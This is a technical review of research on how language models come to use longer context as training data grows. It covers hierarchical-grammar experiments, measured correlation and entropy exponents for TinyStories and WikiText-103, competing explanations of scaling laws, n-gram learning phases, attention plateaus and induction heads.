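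Their simplest test used a one-level language with v = 128 and m = 32. If all rules are equally frequent, the loss should drop in a single step at about vm, or 4,096, examples. With a = 1, the predicted threshold for each rule (v divided by the rule's frequency) ranges from about 200 examples for the most common rules to about 210,000 for the rarest. The excess loss should therefore decline gradually over this thousandfold range, as P^(−a/(1+a)). One-layer transformers followed this curve.

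The deeper levels spread out in the same way. At each level, the rarest rule needs m^(1+a) times as much data as the most common one, while the data requirement still grows by a factor of m² from one level to the next. At a = 1 these factors are equal, so the rarest rules of one level become learnable at the same dataset size as the most common rules of the next, and no range of dataset sizes separates the levels. The steps can still be partly visible even then, because rare rules contribute little to the average loss.

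The slope over many levels stays the same, because unequal frequencies change neither the spacing of the levels nor how quickly the excess loss shrinks from one level to the next. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this with four-layer transformers on a language with v = 32 and m = 8. They varied the bottom-level rules from equally common to a single rule per symbol, and the exponent of the large-scale decay stayed at 1/3. Only the bottom level had unequal frequencies in these experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the same result when all levels have them, but have not shown it.

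When the network has to predict the root of the sequence instead of its last token, the error falls in a single S-shaped drop if the frequencies are equal. If they follow a Zipf distribution, the end of that drop becomes a power law with exponent a/(1+a). For last-token prediction, by contrast, the hierarchy sets the exponent, and the frequencies affect only the local shape of the curve.

### Trees of varying shape

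When the tree is fixed, the network doesn't have to learn which tokens belong together. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) varied the tree by giving each symbol some rules that produce two symbols and some that produce three. Sentences in an L-level language then have between 2^L and 3^L tokens. Two neighbouring tokens may be a complete pair, part of a triple, or the end of one group and the start of another, so the same short string can be parsed in several ways.

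Parley and colleagues trained networks to name the root of each sentence. Theory predicts a single threshold for this task, which depends on v and the number of rules. When rescaled by this threshold, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided for convolutional networks and transformers. Fixed trees also give a single drop for this task, so the result does not show whether varying the tree removes the steps in token prediction. They expected that longer-range correlations would again become usable as the dataset grows, but left token prediction for later work.

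Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, took it up in November 2026. The language has three levels, eight symbols at each level, and two pair rules and sixteen triple rules per symbol. The two kinds of rule are equally likely overall, and there are 1,872 possible tree shapes. Transformers trained on this mixture still learned in stages, and the varying trees added a stage that fixed trees do not have:

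| Stage | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| 1a | Uses the two nearest tokens, but cannot tell whether the last token completes a pair or a triple |
| 1b | Recognises the group before, and so can tell that the sentence ends in a triple |
| 2 | Uses the last two levels of the tree, up to 8 preceding tokens |
| 3 | Uses the whole tree, up to 26 preceding tokens |

Parley calculated from the grammar that the loss is about 1.75 bits in stage 1a and about 1 bit in stage 1b. To check what had changed inside the network, he trained linear classifiers to read particular hidden symbols from its activations. The symbol just before the final group became readable in stage 1b, the one before that in stage 2, and a symbol from a higher level in stage 3.

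By the end of training, the transformers' layers were organised much like the inside–outside algorithm, a standard method for such grammars. The algorithm first works up from the tokens to find which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of text, then works back down to discard readings that do not fit the rest of the sentence. In networks of 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract symbol could be read out from about the middle layer on, and the later layers refined the prediction. A three-layer transformer was enough for fixed trees but did not complete the final stage on varying ones.

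Parley's study plots results against training steps, and each step used 128 new sentences, so the amount of data grew in proportion. His sample checkpoints for the four stages, at 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and about 2.1 million steps, correspond to roughly 130,000, 2.1 million, 34 million and 268 million sentences. In a single run like this, a plateau could mean that the network has seen too little text or that it is slow to use what it has seen. Networks can also plateau during training on much simpler Markov data. Parley's results show that the stages occur in order but, unlike those from Cagnetta and Wyart's separately trained models, do not establish how much data each stage needs.

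The choice of test sentences also makes stages easier to see. Training used every shape, but Parley measured the loss only on sentences built entirely from triples, so every test sentence has its group boundaries in the same places. He chose this shape, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192 in the training mixture, because it is the hardest to learn. The loss averaged over all shapes could well look smoother, because the same lag falls at different levels of the tree in different shapes.

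### What makes the steps, and what natural language lacks

Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the stepwise correlations to the fixed shape of the tree, the equal probabilities of the rules and the lack of ambiguity. Later experiments suggest that these three conditions matter to different degrees. Unequal rule frequencies blur a step because they give each rule its own threshold. Parley's transformers still learned in stages with ambiguity and varying trees, at least when every test sentence had the same shape.

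The steps seem to need a fixed relation between lag and level. The original experiments guarantee one by always predicting the last token. If we instead string eight-token sequences together and look at pairs of tokens anywhere in the text, half of the pairs at lag 4 lie within one sequence, but only one in eight at lag 7 do. Tokens in different sequences are unrelated, so the correlation at lag 7 becomes weaker than at lag 4, and the plateau turns into a slope even though the grammar is the same.

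Natural language has no such fixed relation. A token five positions back may belong to the same phrase or to the previous sentence. Phrases can also contain phrases of the same kind, so some words lie much deeper in the tree than others. Parley and colleagues kept the depth uniform, which they list as a limitation. These irregularities, along with unequal frequencies and ambiguity, give good reason to expect the plateaus to disappear. In the text corpora that Cagnetta and colleagues studied, correlations do follow a power law in the lag, with no levels standing out.

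Whether the steps are visible also depends on the spacing between thresholds. In the artificial language with v = 32 and m = 8, doubling the horizon takes 64 times as much data, which leaves room for a long plateau before the next step. With the correlations measured in TinyStories, it takes only 3.4 times as much. If those stories had a hidden tree with one threshold for every doubling of the lag, the steps would show only if each rise took much less than a 3.4-fold increase in data. Natural text could therefore have a hierarchy of thresholds and still produce a smooth learning curve.

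## What do models trained on different amounts of real text show?

Nobody has a list of the rules that produce natural text, so researchers can't calculate in advance how much data a model needs to use longer context, as they can for an artificial grammar. Instead, they measure how quickly correlations in the text weaken with distance, use this to predict the dataset sizes at which models should start to benefit from longer context, and check those predictions against trained models.

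Cagnetta and Wyart made a first attempt in 2024, using lines from Shakespeare's plays and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They treated each character as a token, which gave them more than a million tokens. They trained small transformers to predict a character from the t characters before it, varying the window length t and the dataset size P. The loss kept falling as a power law in P for long windows but levelled off for short ones, and it did so at smaller P when the window was shorter.

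The loss levels off when the model has enough training text to use its whole window. In Shakespeare's text, the typical correlation between two characters falls with the distance t between them as t^(−1.4). By the signal-to-noise argument, the amount of text needed for a window of length t should grow as t^2.8, so doubling the window should take about seven times as much text. When Cagnetta and Wyart divided each dataset size by t^2.8 and rescaled the losses to match, the curves for different windows fell onto one curve. The Wikipedia curves collapsed in the same way. Under the scaling formula they tested, the loss depends only on the amount of training text when there is far less text than the window requires, so a longer window doesn't help until there is enough text to learn from it.

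### Measuring the two exponents

The 2026 study by Cagnetta and colleagues repeated the test with word-piece tokens and much larger models. It used TinyStories and WikiText-103, a collection of vetted Wikipedia articles, both split into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Most of the models followed OpenAI's GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and about 98 million parameters, but some of those trained on TinyStories were in the style of Meta's LLaMA.

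Cagnetta and colleagues trained a new model for each dataset size, tuning the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and number of passes over the text to get the lowest validation loss they could. They trained the GPT-2-style models for between 8 and 20 passes and the LLaMA-style models for up to 64. They also checked whether larger models did better, using up to 600 million parameters on WikiText. They took these steps so that only the amount of distinct text would limit the loss.

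The theory requires two numbers from each corpus. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated one of them, the correlation exponent β, by counting token pairs at a range of lags and fitting a power law to the largest singular value of the covariance matrix. For TinyStories, they used 15 lags between 1 and 200, since most stories end within 200 tokens, and found β = 0.88 ± 0.06.

WikiText's correlations fall in two stages, with the change at a lag of about 32. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted only the first stage, and a fit to six lags gave β = 0.94 ± 0.16. They deliberately ignored a bump in the correlations near lag 10, which appears in both corpora but is more prominent in WikiText.

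Cagnetta and colleagues used the trained models to estimate γ, the exponent of the conditional entropy H_n, because there are far too many possible contexts to estimate it by counting. For short contexts, the n-gram loss L_n stopped changing as they added training text, which suggests that it had nearly reached H_n. They fitted a power law to this stable part of the loss curve for the model trained on the most text.

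For TinyStories, fitting the settled part (n = 1 to n = 16) gave γ = 0.325. Other architectures and fitting ranges gave values between 0.31 and 0.34. The architectures included Mamba, which has no attention (the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier tokens), and infini-gram, which looks up matching sequences in the corpus. Agreement between such different predictors is good evidence that γ is a property of the text.

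For WikiText, only the first few points had settled, and the central value of 0.265 comes from three points. Three points fix a line so tightly that resampling them gives almost no spread, so Cagnetta and colleagues used four to estimate the error. They say this estimate reflects uncertainty about the choice of fitting range more than statistical error.

### Does the loss fall at the predicted rate?

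If models learn quickly within their horizon, the loss should fall with dataset size as P^(−γ/(2β)). To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models with several window lengths and kept the lowest loss at each dataset size, because no single window length gives a clean curve across all sizes. Long windows are hard to train on small datasets, and short ones stop helping once the horizon approaches their length. They then fitted a slope to the losses for the five smallest datasets, then the six smallest, and so on.

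| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to 5 smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Fitted to 8 smallest datasets | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Fitted to 10 smallest datasets | 0.163–0.181 | – |
| Fitted to 12 smallest datasets | 0.149–0.175 | – |

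The fitted ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the predictions are given with an uncertainty of one standard error. On WikiText, the intervals overlap the predicted range for all eight points. On TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues report agreement for up to ten of the twelve points, and beyond that the overlap is slight.

The agreement is good for a formula with no adjustable exponent, but the fitted TinyStories slope falls as datasets are added. The midpoint of its interval drops from 0.186 with five datasets to 0.162 with twelve, and the central prediction lies above the interval from nine datasets on. The curve should flatten somewhat as the horizon approaches the longest window. It would also flatten because the fits use the full loss, while the prediction is for the loss minus the entropy rate, H_inf.

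The comparison between the two corpora is weaker than it appears in the table. The predicted exponents differ by 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.028, so the measured statistics only just distinguish the corpora. The fitted slopes differ in the predicted direction over the first eight datasets, but two corpora are very few to establish that text statistics set the exponent. For WikiText, the prediction could only hold over a limited range, because its correlations decay at a different rate past lag 32 and the theory would then give a different data exponent.

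### The curves for each context length

Cagnetta and colleagues also looked at each n-gram loss separately, which tests the thresholds more directly than the total loss does. They plotted L_n multiplied by n^γ against P divided by n^(2β). Multiplying by n^γ compensates for the lower entropy of longer contexts, and dividing by n^(2β) expresses the dataset size in units of the threshold. On both corpora, the curves for different n fell on a single curve, for windows of 128 and 512 tokens and for two ways of encoding token positions.

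The horizontal rescaling is a prediction about the models, because its exponent, β, comes from token counts alone. The vertical exponent, γ, comes from the models' own losses at the largest dataset size, so for short contexts, the way γ was estimated guarantees some of the vertical agreement near that size.

Cagnetta and colleagues judged the quality of the collapse by eye, repeating it with other values of the exponent β to see when it got worse. On TinyStories, it became visibly worse when β was outside the range 0.82 to 0.94. On WikiText, the range was much wider, from 0.78 to 1.10. A tenfold longer context requires about 36 times as much text if β is 0.78, and about 160 times as much if β is 1.10.

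The LLaMA-style models are an exception, because their curves line up best with β near 0.65, well below the value measured in the text. With that β, a tenfold longer context would take only 20 times as much data, compared with 58 times for β = 0.88. The formula would also give a data exponent of 0.25, but the total loss of these models is compatible with 0.185, so no single β fits both results. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limited range of the data or to the architecture, and leave the question open. β is supposed to predict the thresholds, so if the LLaMA-style models do reach longer contexts with less data, the horizon depends on more than the text.

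An individual n-gram curve bends near its threshold but does not drop. While the horizon is shorter than n, L_n falls because nearer tokens are becoming useful. Once the horizon reaches n, this improvement runs out and the curve starts to level off towards H_n.

A visible drop at the threshold would be unlikely even if models learned to use each lag in a single jump, because one distant token contributes so little. With γ = 0.325, the 20th token back lowers the conditional entropy by only about 0.6 per cent of the gap between H_1 and the entropy rate. L_n also combines the benefits of every lag up to n, which makes it harder to see the shape of the rise in any one lag's benefit.

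On WikiText, the curves for n above 32 hardly bend within the available data, and Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that many of the context lengths they plot have not reached the bend. At the largest dataset sizes, the horizon is a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. A curve that has not bent can join the collapse without testing its threshold, because if it follows P^(−γ/(2β)), the rescaling puts it on the same line as the others wherever its bend might later fall. The evidence for the thresholds therefore comes from the shorter contexts.

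### What is left to learn after the threshold

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the condition that learning within the horizon is fast on the GPT-2-style models trained on TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length n, they set the threshold at the number of tokens P where the largest singular values of the estimated covariance matrix came close to those of the full corpus. They kept only the models trained on at least ten times that much text. The horizon of these models is well past n, so any further fall in L_n must come from better use of tokens already within reach.

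They fitted these points with H_n + A·P^(−δ). To find H_n, they tried values 0.01 apart and chose the one that made the logarithm of the remaining loss closest to a straight line. Every fitted δ was above 0.185, as the theory requires.

The test is weakest in its estimate of the loss floor, which is fitted to the same points as the slope. A floor set slightly too high makes the remaining loss appear to shrink faster than it does. Contexts of 12 tokens are also short compared with the horizon at the largest dataset sizes, so the test covers the lags that models had the most data to learn.

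These tails are more informative than the collapse about whether learning is abrupt or gradual. L_n is still falling at ten times the threshold and beyond, at a rate that a power law describes. If the full benefit of each lag arrived at its threshold, L_n would be flat from there on. This counts against a literal step at lags up to 12, at least in the average over tokens.

The fit doesn't show how wide the rise is, because it leaves out everything below ten times the threshold, where most of a narrow rise would happen. A lag could gain 90 per cent of its benefit within a twofold increase in data and the rest slowly over the next hundredfold. The curves also consist of separate models trained at a limited number of dataset sizes, so they can't resolve anything narrower than the gap between two neighbouring sizes.

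No independent group appears to have replicated the collapse. Cagnetta and Wyart co-wrote both the 2024 and 2026 studies. Other work does support the general ordering. Wang and colleagues found that, in a single training run, their model learned tokens later if predicting them required more context.

### Power laws without longer context

Several other papers from 2026 give different explanations for why loss falls with more data, and in one of their experiments longer context plays no part. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random walks. In their main example, a walker moves through a network of 8,192 nodes joined at random by about 53,000 links, going from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. The model predicts the next node, which depends only on the current one. Correlations along the walk fade exponentially,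 and neither the nodes' frequencies nor the links between them follow a power law.

The loss nevertheless fell towards its floor as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. The mean squared error of this fit was about 1/24 that of the best exponential fit.

Barkeshli and colleagues then used data more like language. They generated text in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from educational web pages, and found a data exponent of about 0.55. The exponent was 0.47 and 0.46 for text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and 0.51 for the real web pages with a context of 100 tokens. It was therefore almost the same whether only the previous token helped predict the next one or many earlier tokens did.

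A power law in the total loss is therefore not evidence that a model is using longer context. A transformer trained on the one-token text improves only by learning more accurate probabilities for what follows each token. If a learner simply counted token pairs, its excess loss would fall as 1/P, which is faster than the transformers' excess loss fell.

The n-gram curves distinguish the two explanations. In text where only the last token matters, H_n is the same for every n from 1 upwards, so longer contexts give no further benefit and there are no later thresholds to cross. In TinyStories and WikiText, H_n keeps falling and the curves for longer contexts level off at larger dataset sizes. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the exponent of the total loss is poor evidence for a growing horizon, but their result does not weaken the evidence from these separate curves.

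Their exponents of about 0.5 also don't directly contradict the exponents of 0.185 and 0.141, because they subtract a fitted floor from the loss and warn that leaving it out can lower an exponent by more than a factor of two.

### Are models short of text or short of steps?

Liu and Gore (2026) challenge this view more directly in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the number of training steps limits large-scale pretraining, and that the loss falls with an exponent of one third almost regardless of the text. In single-pass training, the same exponent then applies to dataset size.

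Their explanation starts from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model has to make its scores differ widely. Call the scale of these differences s. Once s is large, almost all the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the top two candidates have nearly equal scores, and the share of such cases shrinks as 1/s. The gradient that pushes s up is the slope of this loss, which shrinks as 1/s²:

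ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and the remaining loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Training eight times as long halves this part of the loss. The argument requires varied data, including some cases where the leading candidates are nearly tied, but it doesn't require a power law in the data.

Liu and Gore fitted this to Pythia, a set of openly available models with saved checkpoints, and found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 when they left the exponent free. Published fits to the models from DeepMind's Chinchilla study give dataset-size exponents of 0.28 and 0.37.

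Attention also uses a softmax, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, examined which softmax slows training. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores inside some attention heads (the separate units that select earlier tokens) kept growing late in training, roughly as the cube root of τ, but the scores in the output layer did not.

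They checked this by training a 160-million-parameter model to match the raw output scores of an already trained one, which removes the output softmax from the training loss. Scores in some attention heads still grew at about the same rate, and the tail of the loss still had an exponent near one third. On this account, late training mostly helps attention heads put more weight on the few tokens that matter.

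This would make the gain from context gradual. The theory of Liu and colleagues describes a slow sharpening of attention and includes neither lags nor a threshold. It could also describe how a model learns within its horizon. If the shortfall at each lag shrank with an exponent δ of one third, the horizon would still set the overall rate, consistent with the finding that δ exceeds 0.185 at short lags. But with this exponent, going from 10 to 90 per cent of a lag's benefit on the simple onset curve from the first section would take about 530,000 times as much data.

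If models are instead limited by the number of training steps, a model that ignores a distant token may already have seen enough text to learn to use it, and would do so after training longer on the same text. The experiments on TinyStories and WikiText count against this at their scale. Cagnetta and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest validation loss in their search, so further passes should not have helped much, yet more text still helped. However, Liu and Gore make their claim only for datasets that are already large and varied enough, and these two may not be.

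The exponent is also probably not fixed at one third. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size, the data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a rule for predicting how scaling changes when researchers transform the training data, which would be of little use if the exponent were always the same. The rule recovers the data exponents to within 3 per cent in language, vision and speech.

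Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of language-model training. Exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early stage, when the predicted probabilities are still fairly flat and the data's structure matters more. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the loss falls more steeply. Liu and colleagues, however, object that the analysis behind the lower exponents ignores the irreducible loss.

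If the reconciliation is correct, a growing horizon would explain how models learn to use the nearest few tens of tokens, and sharper attention would explain much of the improvement after that. Researchers could test this by training separate models on far more text. The horizon theory predicts that the models' n-gram curves for contexts of hundreds of tokens will bend one after another, at dataset sizes set by the correlations in the text, whereas the softmax theory gives no reason to expect bends at those sizes.

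## In what order does one training run pick up short and long context?

The experiments on TinyStories and WikiText needed a separate model for each amount of text. Following one model through its training takes less compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues did this by plotting the n-gram loss at each position of a 1,024-token window as training went on, and found that the model learned short-range information first and longer-range correlations only later. They reported this briefly in an appendix and did not establish whether the benefit from each lag grew slowly or arrived all at once.

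### The n-gram phases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined the order in much more detail in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Besides transformers, they trained Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

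The main test used about 78,000 words in ordinary web sentences that were not in the models' training data. It compared the log-probability each model gave a word with the one calculated from n-gram counts in that model's training corpus. Here n includes the predicted word, so the unigram probability is just the word's frequency, the bigram probability uses one preceding word, and the 5-gram probability uses four.

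The correlations between a model's predictions and the n-grams peaked in order of n, from 1 to 5. As the predictions moved towards the longer n-grams, they moved away from the shorter ones. Larger models moved further from the short n-grams than smaller models did, even when the smaller models matched the long ones almost as well.

The architecture made little difference. Michaelov and colleagues trained six models of each type on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, about 42 million tokens into training, different models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 and 169 million parameters, respectively, and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so larger ones might behave differently.

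Raw correlations can mislead because a common word tends to be fairly probable after any context. Even a model that predicts from word frequencies alone will produce probabilities that correlate with 5-gram probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted each model's log-probabilities with a weighted sum of the unigram log-probability, the 5-gram log-probability and a measure of how close the word's meaning is to its context.

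The unigram weight rose sharply at first, while the 5-gram weight dipped slightly below zero. Then the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose sharply, and finally both levelled off. When the unigram weight peaked, a language model had learned mostly how common each word is, and the fit explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

### Why peaks in order are not jumps

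A peak in the correlation with bigrams means that the model's predictions came closest to bigram predictions at that point and then moved on. Smooth learning produces such peaks too. To see why, we can split a trigram prediction into three terms:

log p(next | last two tokens) = log p(next) + gain from the last token + gain from the token before it

Each gain is a pointwise mutual information, the amount by which knowing one more token of context raises or lowers the log-probability of the next token. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses this split to argue that a fit to trigram probabilities can partly succeed even if it captures only the lower-order terms.

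Take an invented model that knows the word frequencies from the start and gives each gain a weight that grows from 0 to 1. Both weights follow the first section's gradual curve with δ = 1. The weight on the last token is halfway up after 1 unit of training, and the weight on the token before it is halfway up after 9. If the three terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 4, 2 and 1, the model's predictions have these correlations with the n-grams:

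| Units of training | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The unigram correlation is highest at the start, the bigram correlation peaks at about 4 units, and the trigram correlation is highest at the end. Both weights in this model change gradually, but the peaks would have come in the same order if both had jumped from 0 to 1.

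To tell the two cases apart, we would need closely spaced checkpoints that show how much extra training each weight takes to rise. The regression weights of Michaelov and colleagues are closer to what we need than the raw correlations are. But their fit includes only unigrams and 5-grams, so the 5-gram weight combines the gains from four different lags.

### Why training can stall at a shorter context

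On artificial data, a run often stops improving for a while between one context length and the next. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion offer an explanation in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025). In their task, every sequence has its own randomly drawn rules for which token follows which, so a model can't memorise the rules and has to work them out from earlier tokens in the sequence. A bigram predictor finds earlier occurrences of the last token and averages what came next, while a trigram predictor does the same with the last two tokens.

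In one experiment, a small two-layer transformer was trained on 32-token sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, where the rules for the next token depended on the last two. At first, both attention heads in the first layer attended evenly to all earlier tokens, and the model ignored token order. The loss then dropped to a plateau on which both heads attended to the previous token and the model acted as a bigram predictor (a circuit of this kind is known as an induction head). Much later, one head moved to the token two places back, the loss dropped again, and the model became a trigram predictor. When the rules depended on the last three tokens, the plateaus matched the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram predictors.

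Varre and colleagues proved that these shorter predictors are near-stationary points. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so small changes to the parameters don't change the loss to first order, and training has no direction to follow.

A small example shows how this can happen when a better predictor exists. Suppose that b follows a or c equally often, and that the next token is always d or e. It is d 90 per cent of the time after "ab" but only 10 per cent of the time after "cb". A bigram predictor uses only the last token, b, so it gives d a probability of 50 per cent and has a loss of 1 bit. A trigram predictor would have a loss of 0.47 bits. But any small adjustment to the prediction after b changes the probability of d in the same direction in both cases, so any gain after "ab" is cancelled by a loss after "cb".

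To do better, the model has to use the token before b, and that takes two changes. A head has to pass this token on, and the next layer has to use it. Neither change has any effect without the other. If each change is 1 per cent complete, the combined effect is only about 0.01 per cent of its final size. Progress is therefore very slow at first and speeds up as each change makes the other more useful.

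The gradient is exactly zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The proof also shows where the stationary points are, but not how long a training run will stay near them.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how long the plateau lasts, using a simpler task in which only one token of the input matters. Attention starts out evenly spread, so in a sequence of T tokens the relevant one receives only 1/T of the attention and its signal is weak. The model slowly learns what to do with the token. This helps attention focus on it, which strengthens the signal. In their small transformers, the length of the plateau grew as T^0.80, so doubling the sequence length made it about 74 per cent longer. If the relevant token appeared four times in the sequence, the plateau shrank to about a third.

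Their theory for a simplified model assumes unlimited data, so a long plateau followed by a sharp drop can occur even when the model has no shortage of examples.

### Importance, not distance, sets the order

The stationary points don't explain why a model learns short context first. Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a predictor using only the token two places back is also near-stationary. In their task, the two preceding tokens are equally informative on average.

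In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers with three attention heads on sequences in which each token depended on the 12 before it, in three groups of four. The nearest group had 1.7 times as much influence as the middle group, which had 1.7 times as much as the furthest.

By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the strongest group. One had moved to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues also trained models limited to the 4, 8 or 12 preceding tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The full model was therefore learning to use each group for prediction at the same time as its heads learned to attend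 to it.

They then reversed the arrangement, putting the most important group furthest away. The model still learned the groups in stages, from most to least important, and the stages were generally easier to see. On this evidence, a language model usually learns to use short context first because nearby tokens are more informative, and it could learn to use an unusually informative distant token early.

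The data threshold P*_n also depends on the strength of the correlation at lag n, and distance matters only because correlations weaken as it grows. A theory based on too little text and one based on slow optimisation therefore predict the same order, so observing that order does not favour either theory.

### Why natural text hides the plateaus

The model learns in separate stages only if each group differs enough in importance from the next. When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the ratio from 1.5 to 1.3, the three stages overlapped more and the bumps in the loss curve became less pronounced. With three equally important groups, the model learned one first and then the other two together.

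In natural text, correlation strength differs little between successive lags beyond the first few. In TinyStories, correlations fall with distance as n^(−0.88), so the correlation at lag 1 is 1.84 times as strong as at lag 2, but the ratio is 1.43 between lags 2 and 3 and only 1.09 between lags 10 and 11. These ratios are only a rough guide, because correlation strength is not quite the same as influence in the artificial task. They suggest that a run might show one or two early stages and then improve continuously. This fits the study by Michaelov and colleagues, where the one stage that stands out is the earliest, in which predictions follow word frequency.

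The artificial tasks also fix which positions matter, whereas in real text these positions vary. Variation in position and frequency would make the plateaus end at different times, as with the steps of the Random Hierarchy Model, so the average loss could fall smoothly.

Attention plateaus may not explain the order in natural text at all. The plateaus depend on attention heads finding the right positions, but Mamba and RWKV models go through the same n-gram phases without attention heads of this type. The explanation would have to cover these models too, perhaps through a similar need for two parts of the network to change together.

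### Too few steps or too little text?

In a single pass over the data, the model sees new text at every training step. The loss curve from one run therefore cannot show whether the model fails to use context at lag 20 because it has seen too little text or because it needs more steps to leave a plateau.

Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on the OpenWebText corpus generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models. They also processed less text per step, about half a million tokens compared with about 2 million for Pythia, so they generally reached each phase with less than a quarter of the text. This suggests that a lack of text did not delay Pythia at these short contexts, but the evidence is weak because the two groups also differed in their corpora and training settings. The effect of model size was also inconsistent. Larger Pythia models generally entered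 the phases earlier, while the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later.

Yüksel and colleagues showed both causes in one artificial task. In one experiment they drew new sequences at every step, so the model never ran short of data, and it still learned in stages. In another they cut the number of training sequences, and the later stages disappeared. With 600 sequences, the model attended mainly to the two strongest groups and hardly at all to the third, even after it had begun to overfit. Further training on the same sequences didn't make up for the missing data. Their standard runs already made nearly 670 passes over the data, with 2,000 steps on 9,000 sequences in batches of 3,000.

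A similar experiment on natural text could use three runs, each with batches of half a million tokens and a complete learning-rate schedule:

| Run | Distinct tokens | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 1 | 200 |
| B | 100 million | 10 | 2,000 |
| C | 1 billion | 1 | 2,000 |

Suppose that on held-out text, the differential loss at lag 20 is near zero in run A and clearly negative in run C. If run B matches run C, run A had enough text but too few steps. If run B looks like run A, the extra steps did not help and the model needed more text. A result in between would mean both text and steps mattered.

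Repetition complicates the comparison. Run B might overfit on short contexts before it has learned anything from lag 20, so the experimenters would have to try several strengths of regularisation and choose the best checkpoint separately for each lag. Repetition can also shorten a plateau. Zucchet and colleagues put one particular token in the relevant position in many different training sequences, and their models left the plateau sooner, even when tested on data without the repetition. Repeating a whole corpus is different, but it could have some of the same effect and put run B ahead of where its text alone would take it.

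The models trained on TinyStories and WikiText come close to this design, because Cagnetta and colleagues tuned the number of passes for each dataset size. Where computing time allowed, they looked for settings that no single change would improve, though they searched less thoroughly at the largest sizes. But they tuned for the total loss, to which distant tokens contribute little, so the best number of passes for lag 20 may be larger than the number they chose. Plotting the differential loss at each lag against the number of passes, with one curve per dataset size, would show whether the models were limited at that lag by too little text or too few passes.

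## Does the formation of copying circuits make the gain from context abrupt?

Most of the stages seen on artificial data blur together when the loss is averaged over ordinary text. But one abrupt change remains visible early in training, when transformers form induction heads and begin to copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text.

Suppose a story mentions "Ivo Kantor", with each name a single token, at positions 12 and 13. At position 90 "Ivo" appears again, and the model has to predict the token at position 91. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

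1. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. Position 13 now holds "Kantor" and the information that "Ivo" came just before.
2. At position 90, the induction head searches for earlier positions preceded by "Ivo". It finds position 13, attends to it and raises the probability of "Kantor".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a name that never appeared in the training text, and across different distances. The lag here is 78, but if the story had first mentioned the name at positions 60 and 61, the lag would be 30 and the same two heads could make the prediction. Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to copy this way.

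### The jump in the in-context learning score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured the benefit of context with an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a window minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The figures below have the opposite sign, so a larger number means a greater benefit.

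The score was under 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) at first, then rose to about 0.4 nats (0.58 bits) in a short window and stayed there for the rest of training. This window was roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump where the loss briefly fell faster. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving after about 50 tokens of context, but afterwards it kept improving well beyond that. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

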